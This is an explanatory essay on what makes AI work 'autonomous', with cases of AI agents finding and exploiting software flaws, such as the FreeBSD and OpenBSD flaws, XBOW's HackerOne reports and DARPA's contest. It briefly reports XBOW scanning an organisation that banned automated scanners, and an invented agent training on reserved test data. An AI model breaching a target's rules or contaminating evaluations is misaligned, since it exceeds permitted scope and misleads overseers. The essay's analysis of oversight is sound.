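# What counts as autonomous AI work when people choose the target and check the result

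## What it means to say an AI did a task on its own

In the ordinary sense of the word, an AI system works autonomously when it carries out a task without a person directing it. Developers now apply the word to systems that find security flaws in software, prove theorems and run scientific experiments. People still contribute to most of this work, usually by deciding what the system should achieve, choosing what it works on and judging the results. Whether the work should still be called autonomous depends on which of these contributions count against that label.

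Suppose an engineer gives an AI system the source code of a web server one evening, asks it to find a security flaw and goes home. By morning the system has reported one, and the engineer spends an hour confirming it. Her company can call the discovery autonomous because nobody touched the system overnight, while a critic can call it human-directed because a person chose the web server and confirmed that the flaw was real. They agree about what happened but disagree about whether choosing the target and checking the result count as part of the task.

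Readers with no stake in the matter can also disagree about how autonomous a system is. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed systems that carry out scientific research and had a second reader classify ten of them independently. The two readings agreed 90% of the time on which materials the developers had released, but only 50% of the time on how autonomous the system was. The second reader worked from abstracts alone, which probably explains part of the gap. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "AI agent" either. Among the leading companies, OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools.

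### Agents and vulnerabilities

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. To make it act, developers surround it with other software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built this way as a loop. The model produces a plan, the surrounding software carries out an action such as running a command, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next round. The paper calls the part that runs the loop the harness and the added tools and memory the scaffold. That difference matters little here, so "scaffold" can refer to all the software and prompts around a model that give it tools, split up its work and filter its output. A run is one attempt by such a system, from the initial request to the final output.

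Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a file name but never checks how long the name is. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory. This flaw is a vulnerability, which *Vulnerability*, a guide from the security coordination centre CERT/CC, describes as an undesirable and probably unintended feature that lets an attacker do things they otherwise couldn't. An exploit is a worked-out way of using the flaw to breach security. Here it might be a file whose overlong name overwrites the neighbouring memory in a way that makes the computer run the attacker's instructions. Finding a vulnerability does not guarantee an exploit, since many flaws only crash a program.

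A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds it, so they have had no chance to fix it. The Financial Stability Board's *Cyber Lexicon* (2023) says only "previously unknown", without specifying to whom. Official usage is generally loose. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists well over a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, including one that covers only a "known weakness" and would exclude zero-days.

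### The seven stages

People can take part in an AI system's work at seven stages, in roughly this order:

1. Setting the objective: deciding what the work should achieve, such as finding a serious flaw or proving a statement.
2. Choosing the target: deciding which program, network, problem or dataset to point the system at.
3. Localisation: narrowing the search inside the target, for example to one file or one function.
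4. Building the scaffold: writing the software and prompts around the model.
5. Intervening: giving the system input during a run.
6. Verifying: deciding whether an output is correct. The verifier may be a program, another model or a person.
7. Selecting: choosing among finished outputs, including the choice of which to publish.

In an invented example, a hospital hires a security firm with the objective of finding out whether an outsider could take over any of its machines. Outsiders can reach about forty of the hospital's programs. An engineer picks as the target the one that receives X-ray images, because it is old and accepts files from other clinics. The program has 600 source files. She suspects the three that unpack compressed images, and she could name them in her request. She could also leave localisation, the narrowing to particular files, to the system. Or she could write a prompt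 that makes the model score every file for likely danger before the search begins, in which case the model does the narrowing by a procedure she devised.

The engineer's scaffold gives the model an isolated copy of the program, a debugger and a tool that detects memory errors. It starts 200 runs and uses a second model to discard duplicate reports. Nobody types anything during most runs. In one run, the program will not compile, and the engineer supplies the name of a missing library. This is an intervention, but it gives no hint about where a flaw might be. Advice to look at how the program handles image width would give a large hint, yet a simple count of human messages would treat the two interventions alike.

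The memory-error tool does the first check and the engineer does the last, reproducing nine of the thirty reported flaws on a clean machine. The other twenty-one turn out not to be real flaws (false positives). Even a reproducible crash may need some judgement, because CERT/CC's definition of "vulnerability" involves the violation of a stated or implied security policy, so somebody has to know what the X-ray program ought to prevent. The firm then sends all nine flaws to the maintainers and writes publicly about the most alarming one.

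A university laboratory, also invented, goes through the same stages. A professor wants small language models to stop losing old skills when they learn new ones. A doctoral student turns this objective into a target by choosing one model, a set of arithmetic exercises as the old skill and translation as the new one. Localisation here means narrowing down the possible causes. The student might tell the system to study only the order in which training examples appear, or might let it choose among the explanations in the literature. The scaffold contains a literature search tool, a budget of computing time and a working training script, and whoever wrote the script has already fixed much of what an experiment can look like. On the second day the student saves the result by noticing that the system is training on exercises reserved for the final test and telling it to stop.

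After the system gets a good score, the student verifies the result by repeating the best experiment with different random starting values, comparing it with the strongest existing method and looking for earlier papers with the same idea. The laboratory also selects which results to publish. Suppose the system finished twelve experiments and the laboratory published one. If all twelve ideas were useless, and each had an independent one-in-twenty chance of looking successful by luck, the chance that at least one looked successful would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A reader who doesn't know about the other eleven experiments can't account for that.

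Human contributions of this sort are common in real research systems. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that could run and found disclosed human input in 21 of them. Typical inputs were a topic, a code template, an existing paper to build on, or approval of each step. The developers of 16 systems disclosed how they had selected their results, while those of the other eight did not. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted work in information theory, reports that people had formulated or selected the consequential question in the cases it covered.

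Published definitions of autonomy cover different parts of this list. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or another AI. By this definition, the engineer who sent the X-ray program to the system is a user, but a colleague who wrote the scaffold a year earlier and the maintainer who confirms the flaw are not. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes autonomy more broadly as acting without external direction or control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of a deployment rather than a model, because the user's supervision and the product's design help determine it.

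### Capability, generality and permission

People often confuse autonomy with capability, which is how hard a task the system can complete. As Feng and colleagues point out, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million actions by customers' agents for autonomy on a ten-point scale. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6, while the more difficult and delicate job of moving containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9. The scores are rough, and Anthropic treats them only as comparisons.

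Measures of time can cause the same confusion. In February 2026 Anthropic cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, only about one in a thousand uninterrupted stretches of work lasted longer than 42 minutes. METR's figure, which newer models have since passed, measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it. An agent might finish a five-hour task in ten minutes, or take longer than a person would.

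Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo self-driving car high on autonomy, because it handles traffic without human control, and lower on generality, because it only drives. They rate ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, lower on autonomy, because it needed a person to start each task and check the answer, and higher on generality, because it could deal with many subjects. A system that finds flaws in image-handling code without help, and can do nothing else, would rate high on autonomy and lower on generality, like the car.

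Permission is what the people responsible allow a system to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil compare a restricted agent to an employee who is fully able to do a job but still has to ask first. They describe a data-engineering agent deployed with less authority than its assessed ability would have supported. Permission covers which tools an agent can use as well as whether it needs approval, so an agent might be allowed to run unsupervised all day but only use a calculator.

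People can let an AI system act without approving each step and still intervene in its work. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. Some of this increase may come from people adjusting a default setting that requires approval. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

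### Why the word matters

A hospital that buys a flaw-finding system needs to know what staff it must still employ. If the system produces thirty reports and nine describe real flaws, someone has to identify those nine. Buyers also need to know when to step in. Lassiter and Bent cite a user study in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and others hesitated to make a request at all because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

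Regulators use the word "autonomous" to decide how much supervision to require. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for tightly restricted agents, and continuous monitoring with a means of override for highly autonomous ones. They tie other safeguards to other properties, with stricter safety measures for systems that can affect the physical world and possibly rules that span several industries for very general ones. A regulator who took "autonomous" to mean "capable" could monitor a powerful system that asks permission before every step while neglecting a mediocre one that never asks. Anthropic, which sells agents and so has an interest in the answer, argues against requiring people to approve every action because this would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

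For scientists, the word "autonomous" matters for credit and for whether anyone can check the result. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that developers had released code for 20 of them, but had released the random seeds or execution records that would let a reviewer reproduce a run for only nine. Without such records, an outsider has little way to tell whether a decisive idea came from the model, the template or a student's remark.

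Risk analysts want to know what would happen if someone else, or no one, were directing the system. If it succeeded mainly because of the engineer's hunch about the image-unpacking code, an attacker without her training would get less out of it. If she supplied only the name of a library, almost anyone could take her place. Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened, and even the company that runs the model may not know. Anthropic acknowledges that when an agent looks autonomous in its data, people may still review the work at a later stage that the company cannot observe.

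## The view that autonomy means no human input after the request

One way to settle the argument about the engineer's web server is to count only what people do during the run. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had "fully autonomously" found and exploited a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, meaning that "no human was involved in either the discovery or exploitation" of the flaw "after the initial request to find the bug". Under this definition, people can take part in every one of the seven stages except intervening, and the work still counts as fully autonomous.

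### The case for the definition

People already treat human work as the worker's own when a client chooses the target and checks the result. Suppose a bank hires a security tester, gives her a week and a list of the systems she may attack, and has its own staff confirm whatever she reports. If she finds a way into the payroll system, she gets the credit, even though the bank put that system on the list. The bank would have a better claim to some of the credit if one of its programmers had told her during the week to look at the password-reset page, because the programmer would have helped with the search itself.

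Human advice during a run can greatly improve an AI agent's results. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared agents working alone in hacking contests with agents working with people. When people only pasted in the text of a challenge, the agent did no better than the fully autonomous ones. When they added pointed questions that drew on their own knowledge, the agent's suggestions improved significantly, and one team got much further on a challenge than any AI-only team. The evidence comes from a few teams, and problems with the agents' computing environment also held the AI-only teams back on at least one challenge. Still, anyone judging an AI system by its results would want to know whether a person had advised it during the run.

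A scaffold can record everything that goes into the model, so an outsider with the log can check whether anyone added anything after the first prompt. For *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* (2026), the security firm Calif published the exact user prompts behind its AI-written exploits so that readers could see how much people had steered the model. Such logs would not usually show why somebody chose FreeBSD, or which hunches went into a scaffold months earlier.

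The same rule makes systems comparable. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Every model worked in the same scaffold with a limit of 300 turns, and software scored the results. Across two versions of the test, Mythos Preview reached the highest tier, running code of its choice, on 21 of the flaws. No other model reached that tier on any flaw in that scaffold, though one did so on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold. No model received human advice, so differences in advice can't explain the gap.

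One of the two versions also shows a weakness in the rule. In that version, the scaffold sent the model extra prompts to wrap up when it neared the limit or to keep going if it stopped too early. The run had no human input after the request, but a person had already written the rules for sending these prompts. Developers can build any advice they expect the model to need into a scaffold in the same way.

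### How Anthropic searched for flaws

Carlini and colleagues used one procedure to find all the previously unknown flaws they describe in detail. Staff put a program and its source code in a container, an environment sealed off from the internet and other systems. They asked the model to rank each source file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that interprets raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. They then assigned a separate agent to each file, starting with the highest-ranked. Giving the agents different files made it less likely that hundreds of them would report the same flaw.

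The prompt was a single paragraph that amounted to asking the model to find a security vulnerability in the program. An agent typically read the code, guessed at a possible flaw and ran the program to test the guess, deciding for itself whether to add debugging code or use a debugger. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that there was a flaw, with a demonstration and steps to reproduce it. A final agent checked whether each reported flaw was real and interesting, which filtered out those that were valid but minor.

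People were involved again at the end. Staff triaged the findings and sent the most severe to professional reviewers, who checked them before anything went to the software's maintainers. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic's researchers had validated the first flaws and written the patches by hand. By November 2026, Anthropic was also sending some findings straight to maintainers, with a warning that these might include false positives (Anthropic, 2026).

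The model did the localisation, but it followed a method that people had devised, as in the hospital example. The team had also narrowed the objective by concentrating on memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. They chose these partly because a tool can confirm them automatically and partly because the researchers knew them well. None of this counts against autonomy under the definition, since it all came before the request or after the output. Carlini and colleagues report that almost all the flaws they identified were found without human intervention between those two points.

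The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw was in the code that handles selective acknowledgements, the messages a computer sends to confirm which pieces of data have arrived. An invalid acknowledgement could crash the machine remotely, and OpenBSD (2026) issued a fix on 25 March. Finding the flaw took a thousand runs of the scaffold and cost under $20,000 in total.

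The FreeBSD flaw was 17 years old. The code that checks the signature on requests to a file server copied part of each incoming packet into a fixed-size area of memory without making sure it would fit. An attacker could use this to take complete control of the server over the network. FreeBSD (2026) published an advisory and a fix on 26 March, and noted that the operating system's core was vulnerable only if a particular module was loaded.

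### Who did what in the FreeBSD, browser and Linux cases

For FreeBSD, staff used the same scaffold and added a request to write exploits, to tell which flaws were the most severe. After several hours and hundreds of files, the model produced a working exploit. Nicholas Carlini, who reported the flaw, later described the work in an email to a critical blogger. Flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) summarises his account. Carlini had written the scaffold, set up a FreeBSD environment, changed the target from Linux to FreeBSD and started the search. The model found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. He then pointed the model at a separate scaffold for writing exploits, and the model wrote an exploit.

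If that summary is right, Carlini made two requests, the second after the discovery. There was no human input during the work if each request started a separate run, but if it was all one run, a person stepped in halfway, though apparently only to send the model on to the next job. It isn't clear from the definition where a run ends, so in principle a developer could steer a system between many short runs and still call each one fully autonomous.

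The blogger complains that most readers would take "fully autonomously" to mean that the model started with nothing prepared for it, when it worked on a chosen program inside a scaffold that a person had built. Some readers probably did take it that way. But Carlini and colleagues defined the phrase in the same passage, and they write in their introduction that the model finds flaws "when directed by a user to do so".

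Even the official credits differ. FreeBSD's advisory credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Anthropic's public record of the flaw, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, credits Claude with the discovery and Anthropic staff with the triage. In his original email to FreeBSD, Carlini wrote that he had used a language model to find the flaw but had validated it himself. These accounts can all be true, and the definition is compatible with each.

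Under the definition, this case does differ from one in which a person kept helping. Three days after the advisory, Calif asked an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write an exploit for the same flaw. Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026) reports that the work took about eight hours and that the person was away from the keyboard for much of it. Carlini and colleagues, apparently referring to this attempt, point out that the older model needed human guidance and Mythos Preview did not.

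Staff were more involved in the work on web browsers. For several browsers, the model found flaws by itself and combined them into a basic attack. Staff then worked with the model to make the attacks more severe. One became a web page that could read a visitor's data from another site, such as a bank, and another became a page that let the attacker write to the core of the visitor's operating system. Carlini and colleagues apply "fully autonomously" only to the earlier part of this work, not to the more severe attacks. Elsewhere, though, they say the model autonomously wrote an exploit that escaped a browser's protective sandbox, and it isn't clear whether this is one of the attacks that staff helped to extend.

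With Linux, staff gave the model a list of 100 publicly known flaws, and it selected 40 as potentially exploitable. They asked it to write an exploit for each of the 40, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. Staff then picked the two successes that they believed best showed the model's abilities and spent several days checking them and writing them up. Each exploit was autonomous by the definition, but the two published ones were chosen from more than twenty, so they show the model's best work rather than its typical work.

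Human expertise can also enter a run without anyone sending a message. When exploiting known Linux flaws, the model referred in a few cases to walkthroughs people had already published. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues prefer to test models on zero-days.

The model was equally autonomous when it failed. It found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them.

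### A contest that banned human input

Anthropic's staff could have intervened in these runs but say they did not. DARPA, the US military's research agency, prohibited intervention in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Teams built systems to find and patch software flaws and, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), could not interact with them after deployment. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, also described human interaction as strictly prohibited. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, reports that the seven finalists' systems ran for around 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

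The organisers chose the code and most of the flaws to be found in it. They picked open-source projects that matter to infrastructure and health care, and planted 63 flaws in them. Experts wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on past flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which corrects an earlier count of 70 planted flaws, reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

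People shaped the search in other ways too. In 32 of the 48 scored tasks, the organisers gave the systems a specific code change to examine, which narrowed down where a flaw might be. The teams had three unscored rounds to improve their systems beforehand, and the organisers checked the patches by hand afterwards.

A strict no-input rule tests how reliably a system runs as well as how good it is at finding flaws. One team's system, Lacrosse, ran out of memory on the machine that assigned its tasks after submitting more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw, and it never recovered. A restart, like the missing library's name in the hospital example, gives no hint about where flaws might be, but the rule banned it along with expert advice. Zhang and colleagues concluded that stability explained most of the gap in scores between teams.

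### Autonomy as a design choice

Carlini and colleagues define autonomy by what people did in a particular case. Feng and colleagues, who define it by the agent's design, distinguish five levels according to the user's role:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent plan together and share out the tasks, and the user can take over at any point.
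3. Consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work but asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
5. Observer: the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but has no other influence.

To show that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose model, tools and request stay the same. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 5, it returns a finished report.

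The two definitions can give different results for the same run. The systems in DARPA's final were at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale because their makers had no way to influence them. Anthropic's searches ran in Claude Code, which lets a user interrupt at any time. If nobody interrupts, the run is fully autonomous by Anthropic's definition, but Claude Code may still rank below level 5. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI, so an agent that relies on another agent's advice may count as less autonomous on their scale, whereas Anthropic's definition excludes only human involvement. Under either definition, people can choose the target and check the final result without making the run less autonomous.

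Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. A tester first gives the agent no help, then only approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes a set of tasks. The tester's log of that last round determines the level. The method is practical, but it makes the level depend on capability, which the definition was supposed to exclude. An agent that passes easy tasks alone but needs advice on hard ones would get two levels, even though its design had not changed.

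They also point out that a difference in level of autonomy may matter little for risk. An agent that can earn money by itself once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that doesn't need the click.

### Whether a fuzzer is autonomous

A fuzzer is a program that feeds random inputs to other software and checks for crashes. Once someone starts it, it can run for weeks without help. Automated fuzzing had found the main flaw behind each of the two Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues wrote up. A fuzzer is fully autonomous by their definition, so full autonomy in that sense can't be what made Mythos Preview's results remarkable.

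Security researchers have applied the word to such tools for years. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the 2016 final of an earlier DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, as the first hacking tournament between machines with no human in the loop. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won the 2025 final, also calls the Cyber Grand Challenge systems "fully autonomous". They used fuzzing and symbolic execution, a technique for working out which inputs would send a program down a given path.

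The 2025 finalists differed widely in how much they left to language models. BugBuster searched for flaws mainly by fuzzing and used language models for supporting jobs such as suggesting starting inputs, while RoboDuck's developers gave the models as much of the work as they could. Both systems ran without human input, as the rules required, so they count as equally autonomous under the definition. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on its programs, starting them at entry points that led to the planted flaws. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model.

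Defenders of the definition can reply that an agent chooses its own next step. Many modern fuzzers adapt to results by keeping the inputs that reach new parts of a program and varying those, but they select only which input to try next. An agent searching the same program can open a different file, add debugging code, switch to a different hypothesis or conclude that there is no flaw.

This freedom seems to help. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed heavily. The flaw appears only when a single frame contains tens of thousands of slices, and ordinary video uses a handful, so random inputs are unlikely to reveal it. In DARPA's final, the competing systems found 22 planted flaws that Zhang and colleagues' fuzzers had missed, and the researchers attribute most of this advantage to language models. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks where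 the organisers had supplied a code change to examine. But finding flaws that a fuzzer misses shows greater capability, which counts towards autonomy only if autonomy is already defined to include choosing one's own steps.

The reply therefore changes the definition by also requiring the system to make its own decisions. Carlini and colleagues' wording requires only that people stay out of the run. Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the capacity to form an intention and act on it as a separate property, agency. In their terms, a fuzzer has a lot of autonomy but little or no agency. This keeps the original definition but makes "fully autonomous" a modest description that fits many older tools.

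Adding the requirement brings the word closer to ordinary usage but makes it harder to apply. A log shows whether a person typed anything during a run, but it shows less clearly whether the model or the scaffold chose a given step, as when Anthropic's procedure had the model rank files from 1 to 5. And if autonomy depends on who makes the decisions, defenders need a reason to count only those made during the run, since Carlini's choice of FreeBSD before the run was also a decision.

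## The view that human goals and human review rule out full autonomy

Some critics also count the decisions people make before and after a run. They say a system isn't fully autonomous if people set its goals or can veto its output.

Human goals and human review are separate objections to calling a system fully autonomous. A spam filter serves a goal that people chose, but it hides thousands of messages that nobody reviews. A research system might choose its own question and still need a professor's signature before it can publish. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) uses "fully autonomous" only for AI that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. Under that definition, readers who learn only that a system is not fully autonomous can't tell which condition it failed.

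### Automation, autonomy and the human veto

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, argues that human review rules out full autonomy. He works at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, an open-source framework for security agents. He borrows the distinction between automated and autonomous systems from robotics. An automated system carries out predefined tasks without human intervention, like a factory robot that makes the same weld repeatedly. An autonomous system perceives its surroundings, reasons about uncertainty and adapts to situations its designers did not explicitly program. A scanner that checks a website for known patterns is therefore only automated, however long it runs unattended. A simple fuzzer would also be only automated, although it counts as fully autonomous under the no-input definition.

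He adapts a scale of six levels from the one that engineers use for self-driving cars:

- Level 0: a person works without any tools, which he considers practically impossible.
- Level 1: a person makes every decision and uses tools for particular jobs.
- Level 2: a language model suggests plans and writes code, and a person carries them out.
- Level 3: the system carries out whole attacks in well-defined situations, while people validate the findings, handle unusual cases and plan repairs.
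- Level 4: the system attempts the whole job, including suggesting repairs, with little human intervention but still under human oversight.
- Level 5: the system handles all security tasks in all conditions without human intervention.

In June 2025 he placed the most advanced systems at Levels 3 and 4 and said that none had reached Level 5, which he compares to a car with no steering wheel. Level 5 requires that nobody control how the system pursues a goal, but it does not seem to require the system to set the goal itself, since a passenger in such a car would still choose the destination.

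Suppose an agent writes a report and a person must approve it before it goes out. The outcome depends on her decision as well as the agent's, even if she reads the report hours after the agent has finished. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that review after the fact still puts a person in the loop, and that "any veto point" disqualifies a system from Level 5. He also doubts that automatic checks could replace a human reviewer, because a scripted test can't settle a case that its author didn't anticipate.

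His concern is practical. A buyer who believes that a tool is fully autonomous may withdraw the staff who were catching its mistakes.

He doesn't apply the levels consistently, though. He writes that a required human click limits a system to Level 3, yet he describes CAI, which has a human supervisor, as working towards Level 4. A later paper, *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), groups Levels 4 and 5 under the label "human oversight only". If oversight includes the power to reject a result, his earlier argument rules out such oversight at Level 5.

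### XBOW and the HackerOne leaderboard

Mayoral-Vilches's main example is XBOW, an AI system that tests websites by attacking them. In June 2025 the company behind it, also called XBOW, announced that the system had topped the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws in their products, often for payment. Waisman (2025) reports in *XBOW on HackerOne* that by August the system had also come first worldwide for the second quarter.

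XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* stated that the system "requires no human input", but it also described work that people did. HackerOne listed hundreds of thousands of potential targets, each covered by an organisation's written rules. The company used language models and "some manual curation" to work out which targets it was allowed to attack. This did not always work, and one organisation that prohibited automatic scanners expelled XBOW for that reason. The company also built software that scored targets on features such as login forms, protective software and the number of reachable pages. The software grouped near-identical sites so that XBOW would not search the same thing twice.

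XBOW then looked for flaws, and separate programs called validators tested what it found. For example, if XBOW reported that an attacker could run a script on a page, a validator opened the page in a browser to see whether the script ran. The company's security team reviewed the reports before submitting them, a step the announcement attributes to HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. When the company published its announcement, the organisations had resolved 130 and acknowledged another 303, most of which they had not fixed. They had marked 208 as duplicates, 209 as merely informative and 36 as not applicable, and had not decided on 158. These figures contradict the company's claim that the organisations had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, although some of the informative reports did describe real flaws of kinds that an organisation's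 rules excluded.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that the review showed XBOW needed a human safeguard. He adds that people wrote the prompts, built the tools and guided the system's decision logic, and concludes that it was "a powerful assistant, not an autonomous hacker". He and XBOW both have a commercial interest in the question, since his company's framework competes with XBOW.

XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, took a different view in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*. He called XBOW "a completely autonomous system" but added that somebody has to decide what to point it at. The company defended its position more fully in March 2026, in reply to an international report that had concluded fully autonomous attacks were not yet possible. In *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, Ziegler (2026) wrote that people had reviewed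 the findings for compliance and "did not participate in discovery or exploitation".

One of Ziegler's examples shows how much XBOW could do between the request and the review. It started from a minor flaw in a website that processed images. Over 48 steps, it made the server convert the contents of a private file into the pixels of an image one pixel high, and then reconstructed the file byte by byte. Ziegler says no person took part, but he concedes that XBOW works within the agreed limits of a security test.

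XBOW and its critic, Mayoral-Vilches, therefore agree on most of what people did. XBOW's *Human-in-the-Loop AI Pentesting* uses "human in the loop" for arrangements in which a person must approve each stage. It describes XBOW's own product as AI that works autonomously while people set the scope, review the results and step in if needed. Mayoral-Vilches would count those people as in the loop.

### What the review added

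HackerOne required the review. Prins had set out its rules for AI systems in *Welcome, Hackbots* in February 2025. The rules did not allow these systems to work in a fully autonomous manner "yet", and they required human experts to investigate, validate and confirm every potential flaw before submission. XBOW would have needed reviewers even if it had never made a mistake, so their presence alone doesn't show that it was unreliable. But staff who followed the rules had to establish that each flaw was real, not just check the paperwork, and Ziegler's phrase "for compliance" understates that work.

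The number of findings that the reviewers rejected would help show what they contributed. XBOW had published only the number submitted, so a commenter in an online discussion of the announcement, which frontpage reproduces, asked for the number rejected. De Moor told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate ranged from 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw. At 10%, reviewers would have to remove ten of every hundred findings. HackerOne would receive a better list, but XBOW would still have found the other ninety flaws without the reviewers' help.

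Human hunters face similar checks. GitHub's *Raising the bar*, which explains the rules of the company's bounty programme, tells everyone to validate the output of their tools before submitting it. The organisation receiving a report can then reject it. As with the bank's security tester, these checks don't reduce the hunter's credit for finding a flaw.

The reviewer might also be a machine. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* describes how, between July and September 2026, the platform increased its use of AI agents to close clear spam and duplicate reports. If HackerOne allowed software to do the checking that XBOW's staff did in 2025, the veto argument would imply that XBOW had become more autonomous without any change to its code. That conclusion makes sense if "the system" means the whole process that ends with a submitted report, but not if it means the AI that finds the flaws.

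A veto may also have little effect in practice. Ziegler argues that AI systems work too fast for a person to notice a problem and stop them in time, so XBOW uses software to check each action before it happens. A supervisor who could never react in time contributes less to the outcome than a reviewer who rejects half the reports, but Mayoral-Vilches's argument applies equally to both. Read literally, "any veto point" would even include an off switch, which Feng and colleagues allow at their highest level of autonomy. Full autonomy would then require a system that nobody could stop. Readers who learn that a system is less than fully autonomous in this sense learn something about how people manage it, but very little about what it can do alone.

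### Agents that generate their own goals

The objection that people set the goals has an older basis in the theory of software agents. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, define three nested categories. An object is anything with attributes and possible actions. An agent is an object with at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to bring about. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can lead it to generate goals.

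For Luck and d'Inverno, a coffee cup on a table is an object. It becomes an agent when someone fills it, because it then serves that person's goal of storing coffee. It can't be autonomous, because it can't generate a goal. Luck and d'Inverno need the third category, autonomous agents, to avoid an infinite regress. If every agent took its goals from another agent, no goal could arise, so some agents must produce their own. A motivation such as greed does not describe any particular state of the world, but it may lead someone to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

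By this standard, an AI system that only carries out requests is not autonomous at all, however long it works alone. The same objection applies to early discovery programs such as BACON, which found equations to fit data that people gave it.

One of Luck and d'Inverno's own examples makes their standard less demanding. They imagine a factory robot with three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot generates goals from these, such as fitting the next tyre, recharging or pausing before it overheats. They are willing to call it autonomous, even though a designer would presumably have chosen its motivations. So by their standard, a machine can be autonomous when people choose its motivations, as long as it derives its own goals from them.

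This makes it hard to classify a system that works from broad instructions. If the hospital's engineer asks the system to find a flaw in the X-ray program, it adopts her goal. If she asks it to keep the hospital secure and it decides to examine the X-ray program, it has produced a goal from something that resembles a motivation. Luck and d'Inverno distinguish goals from motivations by whether the instruction describes a state of affairs, but "a secure hospital" could be read as either.

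Castelfranchi, another agent theorist, treats autonomy as a relation. His *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. In a later talk, Castelfranchi (2011) explained that one thing is autonomous from another for a particular goal in a particular context, and that the complete form of autonomy is having one's own goals. In these terms, Claude Mythos Preview had executive autonomy from Anthropic's staff in finding the FreeBSD flaw but lacked motivational autonomy, since it did not choose FreeBSD independently of them.

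### Scales that reserve the top level for choosing problems

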